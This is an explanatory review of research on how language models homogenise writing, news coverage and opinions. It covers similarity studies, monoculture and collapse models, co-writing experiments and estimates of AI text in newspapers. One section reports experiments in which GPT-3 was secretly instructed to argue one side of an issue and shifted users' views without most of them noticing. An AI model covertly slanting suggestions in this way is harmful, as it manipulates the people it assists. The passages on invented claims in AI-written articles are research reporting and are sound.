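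In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and calculated embedding similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

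The average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how answers with unrelated ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this as a reference for the scale rather than a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above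 0.8.

In Jiang and colleagues' test, 61.2% of all pairs of answers had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains after accounting for that.

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models' metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each response compared time to, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models. It appeared in 90.2% of responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, while the weaver appeared in only 3.3% of those.

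This correction offers publishers little reassurance, because models share a stronger lean when nearly all of them make one choice than when they are split between two. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knew how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers to find out, but suspected that LLMs had written most of the answers.

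Models from different companies are still not interchangeable. When Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 from 25 models, the 50 came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a random draw would have included about 22 models, whereas if the models had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one. Across 12 topics, the strongest rewordings of the prompt also reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses the labelling model could classify, though the number of different ideas did not reliably rise.

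### How a common slant adds up

Suppose, for illustration, that news sites use one model to draft 1,000 articles about rent control, and that 300 of the drafts rely mainly on landlords as sources. If editors correct a third of those, 200 articles are published with the same slant. The correction rate is a guess based on Biro's study of doctors, and editors may correct slant less often.

Suppose human writers also produce 200 slanted articles, but 100 favour landlords and 100 favour tenants. Score each article +1 if it favours landlords, −1 if it favours tenants and 0 if it is balanced. The model's articles average 0.2, while the human ones average zero. A publisher that only counted slanted articles would find no difference between the two sets.

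In practice, nobody knows in advance which way a model will lean on a new subject. Statisticians can describe this uncertainty with the variance of the average lean. Let σ² be the variance of one article's lean across subjects, and ρ the correlation between the leans of two articles on the same subject. For n articles, the variance of their average lean is

σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

The 1/n term comes from the quirks of individual articles, which cancel out as the number of articles grows. The term with ρ comes from what the articles have in common, and adding more articles doesn't remove it.

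| Number of articles | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.208σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.2008σ² |

If the slants of any two articles have a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand articles balance each other about as well as five independent ones would. A modest shared slant can therefore dominate the coverage as a whole.

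Using several models helps to the extent that their slants differ. Suppose four models write equal shares of a very large number of articles, and the slants of articles by the same model have a correlation of 0.2. If articles by different models are uncorrelated, the variance of the average slant falls from 0.2σ² to 0.05σ². If their correlation is 0.15, it falls only to about 0.16σ². The similarity that Wenger and Kenett found between models is a reason to expect less benefit, though similarity scores don't convert directly into correlations between slants.

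Shared errors also make it harder for readers to check one article against another. If two news sites each get a figure wrong in 5% of their stories, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same story only 0.25% of the time. If the same model causes all their errors, both could be wrong about the same story up to 5% of the time. A reader comparing the two sites would then find the same wrong figure in both and might take it as confirmed.

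The correlation between human journalists' slants is above zero, however, because they use the same news agencies and press releases and often have similar backgrounds. A model worsens the problem only if it makes the slants of different articles more alike than they already are. It could improve the overall balance if its slant opposed the prevailing one. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same kinds of slant in coverage from before and after newsrooms adopted the model.

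### Monoculture, collapse and retraining

Publishers may have good reasons to choose the same model even if the public would be better off with several. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen in a model of hiring. Two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator. The firms choose in turn, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

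A hiring algorithm may be more accurate than either of two firms' own evaluators, but if both firms use it, they share its mistakes. If one firm used an independent evaluator instead, the candidates would get a second, separate assessment. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had used evaluators.

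The result assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes and that the firms compete for the same people. The assumption about competition doesn't fit publishing well, because ten newspapers can all interview the same tenant. But the general problem still applies. Each publisher may be right to choose the most accurate model, but if they all choose it, they lose the chance that one newsroom will notice what another missed.

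Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) defines knowledge collapse as a process in which people increasingly get their information through a "partial and increasingly narrow subset of views" (quoted in Wright and colleagues). In his simulation, people could draw on the full range of knowledge or on a cheaper AI source that left out the rarer parts. When the AI source was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as without the discount.

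If people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, they will make the extra effort to find it, and the collapse Peterson describes will be milder. The outcome also depends on what AI leaves out. Wright and colleagues' figures support the assumption that models offer a narrower range than a web search, but not the idea that the range keeps narrowing, because most newer models made more varied claims. Their topics were well documented, though, so the results offer little evidence about obscure knowledge, which would be the first to disappear.

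A mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, deals only with style. It treats a writer's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often she uses a certain phrase or sentence structure. Each time she uses an LLM, her style moves towards a mixture of her own preference and the LLM's style. If the LLM stays the same, she ends up with

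final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × LLM's style

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer likes to open 40% of her paragraphs with a question, and another only 20%. If λ is 0.5 for both, the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, whatever the LLM's own habits are. If λ is 1, it disappears.

Developers may also retrain the LLM on what the writers produce. If λ is the same for everyone, the LLM's style then moves to a weighted average of the writers' preferred styles. The gap between the writers' styles is as small as before, but the LLM's original style no longer affects their final styles. Models that adapt to individual writers can preserve more of the differences between them.

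These results assume that each writer's preference stays fixed. If people come to prefer what they read or co-write, the original style could have a lasting effect. Experiments have tested whether people's opinions shift this way as they write. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each gains clarity but ignores the value of her distinctive style to others. They illustrate the model with artificial data, so it identifies which conditions matter but does not predict how far real writing will converge.

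Retraining can also damage the LLM itself. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, quality can fall and rare material can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one article in 1,000 uses a certain expression. A random sample of 500 articles has about a 61% chance of omitting it. If it does, a model trained only on that sample can't pass the expression on.

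Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors kept growing when each generation of models learned only from the previous one's output, but stayed limited when developers added the new text to the original human data. A model trained on both kinds of text may still be slanted.

### When imitation adds variety

News sites often rewrite each other's articles, and a simulation with real news suggests that AI rewriting can sometimes make coverage more varied. In *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) took 104,761 articles that Danish news organisations published online in 2022, and grouped them into 9,267 news events. They then replaced between 10% and 50% of the originals with new versions that GPT-4o wrote in the style of named news outlets. The model either rewrote one article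 or combined two about the same event.

The researchers then calculated the average similarity between articles about each event, both for the full collection and for a more varied one without the articles that relied on Ritzau, Denmark's national news agency.

| Original coverage | Effect of rewriting one article | Effect of combining two articles |
|---|---|---|
| Similar (with agency material) | More varied | More varied |
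| Varied (without agency material) | Less varied | More varied |

The effect of AI on the variety of news coverage depends on how similar the articles were to begin with and on how publishers use the model. When ten outlets print nearly the same agency report, almost any rewriting makes their articles less alike, but when each has done its own reporting, replacing one outlet's article with a rewrite of another's removes some of that variety. The share of articles written by AI also mattered. An AI article differed most from the rest of the coverage when AI had written 10% of the articles, and least when it had written half.

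The gains partly reflect the instructions, which told the model to make its articles distinctive. A newsroom that just asked for a quick rewrite might get less variety. Johansen and Baumann did not check for invented details, which can make two articles look more different. They also had not tested whether readers would notice the differences the software measured.

More varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied reporting. The AI articles were shorter than the originals, mentioned fewer numbers, people, organisations and places, and tended to be more emotionally charged. The similarity scores between AI articles fell within a narrower range than those between human ones, which suggests that the model had its own recognisable style even when it imitated different outlets.

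If ten sites had the model rewrite an agency report on the rent cap, the articles could score as more diverse on a similarity measure even if some of the shorter versions left out the tenants' union.

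## Experiments on whether writers who use AI converge

In the Danish simulation, a model wrote the replacement articles and nobody edited them. People who write with a model add their own ideas and wording, which could keep their texts different from one another. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without a model, then measure how similar the texts are within each group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already write differently from those who avoid it.

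No single text can show homogenisation. A story can be more original than anything its author would have written alone and still resemble the stories of everyone else who used the same model. Researchers therefore compare texts in pairs. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, gave each essay a homogenisation score:

score = sum of its similarities to the other essays on the topic ÷ number of those other essays

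Suppose three columnists write about the rent cap. If the first column has a similarity of 0.5 with the second and 0.3 with the third, its score is the average of the two, 0.4. A group's score is the average of the scores of all its essays. The groups should write texts of similar length, because length alone can change these scores.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They did not select participants for writing skill. Some participants worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who did not yet know that some writers could use AI, then rated the stories.

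Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. The usefulness ratings included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and their ratings caught up with those of the high scorers, which hardly changed.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from AI and by 0.72 points when they could get five. Doshi and Hauser describe the increase as roughly a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was 8.1 points. That comparison is rough because a range depends only on the two most extreme stories, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its practical size.

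Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% more similar to the model's ideas than stories by writers without it, which is a sign of anchoring. Anchoring makes stories converge only if the model gives different writers similar ideas, and unedited model output is often similar.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories. A magazine editor who judged submissions one at a time would see the gain but not that the stories had become more alike.

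Padmakumar and He tested whether the kind of model affects how much writers converge. They hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting and collected 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session a participant wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Participants had to ask for suggestions at least five times in each assisted essay but could reject them all. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

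| How people wrote | Homogenisation score | Share of unique key points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 94.1% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 92.7% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 87.7% |

A model summarised the essays' key points, and the scores compare those points by the words they share in the same order. The share of unique points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but it was lowest for essays written with InstructGPT at every threshold the researchers tried. InstructGPT, the tuned model, reliably made the essays more similar, while the difference between writing with GPT-3 and writing alone could be due to chance.

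The extra repetition came from text that InstructGPT supplied, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times across the essays. The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive when they had AI help, and the points they contributed were no more similar with InstructGPT than with GPT-3.

This result supports the view that tuning causes much of the narrowing, but switching to untuned models is unlikely to help publishers much. GPT-3, the untuned model, fell between the other two conditions on most measures, so it may have had a small effect that 100 essays were too few to detect. Untuned models are also poor at following instructions, so commercial writing assistants use tuned ones.

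### Nineteen studies combined

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more similar to its group than a randomly chosen unassisted result is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

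The effect is small but statistically significant, and it held up when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis and checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. The 61 effect sizes in the analysis come from only 19 studies, and they are not fully independent evidence because results from the same study tend to agree. The researchers used a three-level model to allow for this. Although the average effect is reliably above zero, the effect on a particular kind of writing may be much larger, or absent.

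The degree of convergence depended on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four types of task in the analysis: open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, generating ideas for a specific problem such as improving public transport, writing, and visual art. People converged most when they generated ideas for a specific problem, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

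An editor's request for ten angles on the rent cap is similar to the public transport task. If the pattern carries over, newsrooms may converge more when they use AI to choose what to write about than when they use it to write. An edit history would not show this, because the reporter could write every word of the article herself.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks, after they had stopped using AI. This result comes from a small group of studies, and the researchers call it preliminary. It seems to conflict with Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own contributions did not change.

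### Indian and American writers

Writers can also converge on the habits of one group among them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to receive GPT-4o suggestions for continuing their sentences by up to ten words.

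| Texts compared | Increase in similarity with AI (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, both using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans not using it | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians not using it | 0.12 |

AI made the texts more alike within each country, and more so between the countries. The last two rows show that Indians who used AI moved further towards the Americans' natural style than Americans who used it moved towards the Indians'. Both effects are small, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the difference between them.

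The paper's p-values are also too low, because it treated every pair of texts as independent evidence. The 24 Indians who wrote without AI produced 96 texts, but these form 1,104 pairs, with each text appearing in 23 of them. The effect sizes are still useful, though less certain than the paper presents them.

A second test used software trained to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6% for texts written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with the 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. The emails gave people little reason to mention dishes or festivals, so the software must have relied mostly on how Indians and Americans phrase a request, and that difference nearly vanished with AI. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since AI reduced grammatical errors by a similar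 amount in both countries.

The model's suggestions are the best evidence for the direction of convergence. The first food it proposed was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity it proposed to Indian participants was never the one they wrote about. People mostly ignored these suggestions. Three Indians who used AI named sushi as their favourite food and none without AI did, but that is too few to show that anyone's choice changed.

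Indians who used AI but kept their own subject sometimes described it more generically. One person writing without AI about biryani, a spiced rice dish, mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while another using AI wrote about "rich flavors and spices". In AI-assisted essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, family gatherings and gifts replaced worship of the goddess Laxmi. But the AI-assisted essay that Agarwal and colleagues print as an example still mentions oil lamps and fireworks.

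The suggestions also increased the variety of vocabulary within the Indian texts to the level of the American ones. A publisher that used lexical diversity to check for homogenisation would have seen an improvement. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that LLMs generally make the wording of texts more diverse while making their ideas more alike.

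### Changes in meaning and position

Agarwal's participants received a few words at a time from a model. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran the tests on essays about self-driving cars, let people have a model write as much as they liked. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and allowed the other 55 to use GPT-4o mini however they chose.

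Of those 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with the model. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among them than among people who wrote without AI. The heavy users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Their essays also clustered tightly in meaning, while the light users' essays varied about as much as those written without AI.

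The experiment can't show that the model led people to abandon their opinions, because participants were randomly given access to it but chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more likely both to let the model write the essay and to end up neutral. The questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing, not money, so the heavy users' initial views are unknown. Doshi and Hauser avoided this problem by comparing everyone who had access to AI, including those who never asked it for an idea, with everyone who did not.

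The self-driving car essays allow a better comparison of human and model revisions. The students had revised their own drafts after receiving comments from an expert, and Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the same drafts and comments.

The students made small changes in meaning, in various directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in the same direction. The models' revisions ended up in a range of meaning that none of the human essays occupied. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronoun use by 40% to 60%, which removed much of the first-person experience. They used more adjectives and more emotional words, both positive and negative. The researchers also conclude from examples that the essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars, but they did not count how many changed sides.

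Abdulhai and colleagues write that the shift persisted even when they asked for minimal edits, but their appendix shows that this instruction was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is a request for a complete rewrite. The shift was far smaller when they asked for grammar corrections. On one measure, two of the models moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05 with the grammar instruction and by 0.24 to 0.35 with the "minimal" one.

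Some of the changes under the grammar instruction may also have come from the models following the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. On another measure, the models shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when they received only the grammar instruction. When the expert's comments were added, two of the models shifted them by 0.033 and 0.042. An editor who wants only corrections should therefore ask only for corrections and leave out any notes about the argument, but she would still have to compare the two versions.

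### Suggestions with an opinion

In the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, writers keep their original preferences no matter how much they use AI. Experiments with deliberately biased assistants test whether this is true of people's opinions.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

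Participants who wrote with the model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the model's position in their posts. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole, so they were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. People who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most towards the model's position, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as far. Participants chose their own pace, so the extra time may not be why the slower ones shifted less.

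The effect on participants' opinions was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical model had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Most participants did not notice the slant. Its suggestions were judged unbalanced by 10% of those whose views matched the model's slant and 30% of those whose views opposed it.

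Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and later in *Science Advances* (March 2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' writing and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were again unaware of the bias.

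The researchers warned some people before the task that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been, but "their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions changed people's views more than reading prewritten arguments did. This fits an old idea in psychology that people infer some of their beliefs from their own behaviour. Someone who has just typed or accepted a sentence against rent control may come to see it as her own opinion.

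If AI suggestions shift an editor's views, she would be less able to catch slant. If the editor of the rent story writes with suggestions that favour landlords, she may come to favour them too, and then find the article's choice of sources more reasonable than she did before. A colleague who had not used the tool would be better placed to judge the sources.

A model can shift writers' opinions without making them converge. If it moved every writer the same distance in the same direction, they would disagree with each other as much as before, though their articles would share a slant. Their views become more alike only if the model moves writers who disagree with its suggestions further than those who agree, or draws both groups towards one point. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who probably disagreed with the model's suggestions accepted fewer of them, which works against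 convergence.

These experiments used strongly biased assistants, so they don't show how ordinary ones affect writers. A commercial model may lean only slightly, or in different directions on different subjects. The surveys also came soon after the writing, so they can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

### When AI ideas add variety

In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, seeing many AI-generated ideas made a group's own ideas more diverse, but seeing only a few did not. More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at examples of creative ideas, some from ChatGPT and the rest from earlier participants, and then came up with their own. Individual ideas did not become more creative, whether people saw many AI examples or few.

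The two experiments used different comparison groups, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Doshi and Hauser's. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who had seen no examples. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who saw no AI ideas still saw examples from other participants, which can anchor people too. In that setting, a model's ideas add something from outside the group. Similarly, in the Danish simulation, rewriting added variety to coverage that relied on one news agency.

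Both results could therefore hold within one newsroom. Reporters who follow the same rivals all day may get fresh angles from a model, while columnists who normally draw on their own experience may lose some of theirs. How people use the model also matters. Ashkinaze's participants read the AI's ideas and then wrote their own, whereas someone who accepts a suggested sentence puts the model's words into the text.

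### From paid participants to publishers

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who wrote a few sentences for a few dollars. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes of work, and Agarwal and colleagues paid $2 for four short texts. Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for a good story. A columnist whose name is on the article and whose readers come for her voice has much more reason to reject a bland suggestion than they did.

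Some published articles are written at least as hastily as the essays in these experiments. Padmakumar and He's participants took about 15 minutes to write an essay, and the assisted essays were roughly 370 words long. At Quartz, the writer with 52 articles in a day had at most about nine minutes for each article of similar length. The experiments may represent this kind of publishing quite well, but a magazine that spends weeks on a feature rather badly. Experience doesn't fully prevent convergence, because Padmakumar and He recruited people who had written or edited before, and their essays still became more similar.

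A bigger difference is that the participants did no reporting. They wrote about imaginary adventures, their favourite food or their opinions, so the content could come only from them or from the model. A reporter who has interviewed six tenants has material that neither a model nor a rival reporter could supply. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much the content of original reporting would converge. They are a better guide to opinion pieces, list articles and general explainers, which a writer can produce without gathering new information.

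The participants who wrote alone had no style guide, editor or news agency report to work from. Newspaper articles already share many of those influences, so AI may have less variety of style to remove. Everyone in an experimental group also used the same model with the same settings, which made their texts more likely to converge than those of publishers with different tools and prompts.

A single session can't show habits that build up over months. Someone who accepts a third of her text from a model every working day may gradually change how she writes the rest. Padmakumar and He acknowledge that repeated use could change their finding about people's own words.

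Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence that professional stakes make people more careful. They took 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, each with one review that a detector classified as human-written and one it classified as fully AI-generated. The conference did not allow AI-generated reviews, and senior researchers could see the reviewers' names, so reviewers had good reason to check what they submitted.

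The two kinds of review still emphasised different things. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the study's abstract describes the difference as a full point. Each pair of reviews covered the same paper, so the quality of the papers can't explain the gap. The reviewers' habits might explain it, since people who have a model write their reviews may never have paid much attention to clarity.

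## Changes in published text since ChatGPT

Outside experiments, not all writers use AI, so the size of any change in published text depends first on what share of articles involve it. Researchers have estimated this share with detection software. They have also compared texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to see whether writing has become more uniform.

### How much of the news is AI-written

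The best estimate for American newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed any use of AI.

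The share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles but 4.5% of opinion pieces. Some of the heaviest AI use was in weather reports. Pangram flagged 81% of those from Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner. A machine-written forecast probably affects the variety of the news much less than a machine-written account of a council vote.

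Russell and colleagues also found invented claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in human-written ones. Part of this gap may come from where the articles appeared, since small newspapers have fewer people to check facts, whoever writes the text.

All these figures depend on the detector's accuracy. Pangram's maker, which employs some of the study's researchers, says the detector wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, while an independent test found a rate of 0.08%. Even at the higher rate, only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 flagged articles would be human-written.

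False positives matter more where AI text is rare. In the news pages of the three large papers, where Pangram flagged 0.7% of articles, a false-positive rate of 0.08% would account for about 11% of the flags. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would be useless there, because it would flag about 1% of articles, more than Pangram did, even if nobody had used AI.

Detectors also miss AI text. If both error rates are known, one can correct for them:

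true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, compared with monthly rates of 0% to 2.2% before AI tools became popular. But it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using an LLM. If the detector catches 40% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts, the true share of AI texts would be about 26%. This is only an illustration, because some authors who acknowledged using an LLM may have used it just to change a few words.

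*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised about 2.5% of articles in a sample of Turkish news from 2023 to 2026. Most of these could be false positives, because the medical detector flagged nearly as large a share of papers in some months before anyone was likely to have used such tools.

Detectors' error rates also vary with the writer. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, found that seven older detectors misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Liang also found growing AI use in press releases from companies and the United Nations. If a local paper prints such a release unchanged, a detector may flag the article even though no journalist used a model.

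In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of pages across the web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected the results of two detectors for false positives and false negatives. The share was lowest on the most widely linked sites (11.6%) and highest on the least linked (27.5%), which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Large and small newspapers differ in a similar way.

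The newspaper figure may therefore be higher now than in 2025, but it hasn't necessarily grown at the same pace. Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the firm Graphite that the AI share of newly published English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The share among all existing pages can still rise while the share among new ones is stable, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

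### Writing complexity has become more uniform

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in seven datasets containing more than 880,000 texts: stories from Reddit, local news, abstracts of computer science preprints, student essays, Facebook posts, written reactions to news articles, and speeches in the US Congress. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

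The researchers gave each text a score for writing complexity, which averages five features:

- the type-token ratio
- the number of words that occur only once
- the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same
- the unpredictability of the vocabulary (its Shannon entropy)
- the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically

They then calculated the variance of these features across each month's texts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the texts differ. If three articles about the rent cap have type-token ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is about 0.0067. If the ratios become 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56, the mean rises to 0.55 but the variance falls to about 0.00007. The average article now has a more varied vocabulary, but the three articles are more alike. In the real data, too, the averages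 of the features rose while their variances fell.

Three of the datasets were large enough and covered enough years to show changes over time. Sourati and colleagues tested whether the variance dropped when ChatGPT came out and whether its trend changed afterwards. They also used a Granger test to check whether the variance can be predicted better from its own history and the past share of AI text than from its own history alone.

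| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Trend afterwards | Did AI use predict the variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None reliable | Falling | Yes |
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None reliable | Falling faster | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling | No |

A Granger test can't establish a cause, because something else may drive both series. Still, the results for Reddit and the preprints are consistent with people gradually taking up AI. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reported that the diversity of writing styles dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, but in the published results, only local news had a sudden drop.

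### The puzzle of local news

The local articles came from Patch, a network of community news sites with thousands of contributors. These results are the most relevant to news publishers but also the hardest to interpret.

The test found no link with AI use, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The Patch data end in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the test used AI shares from up to 20 months earlier. This left little data to estimate many effects, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

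The sudden drop is also hard to attribute to AI-written articles. If AI articles have the same average complexity as the rest, the total variance falls by

share of AI articles × reduction in variance among them

Even if AI had written 9% of Patch's articles and halved the variance among those articles, the total variance would have fallen by only 4.5%. AI's share was presumably much smaller in the first weeks after the release. If AI articles differed from the others in average complexity, they could even have raised the total variance. A change in Patch's contributors or in the length of its articles seems a more likely cause of an immediate drop. Longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios and more words that occur only once. The description of the complexity score mentions no correction for length.

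Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected news from stronger effects. But they chose Patch partly because its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets, so this explanation is not very convincing. They also suggest that journalists may imitate AI text they have read, which is possible but unlikely to happen within a month.

### What happens when a model polishes a text

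Sourati and colleagues tested the effect of AI more directly by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

That range leaves out some exceptions. The main results cover 12 combinations of model, type of text and request (to rephrase the text or to improve its grammar), and ten of them reliably reduced the variance. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories had no clear effect, and when Llama improved the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The grammar request also asked for any other necessary revisions, so it allowed more than light correction. The researchers did not test the variance of rewritten news, because they chose the two types of text with the strongest link to AI use.

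The rewritten texts largely kept their core content. In a comparison that included 1,000 Patch articles, 87% of rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of Reddit texts, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3.

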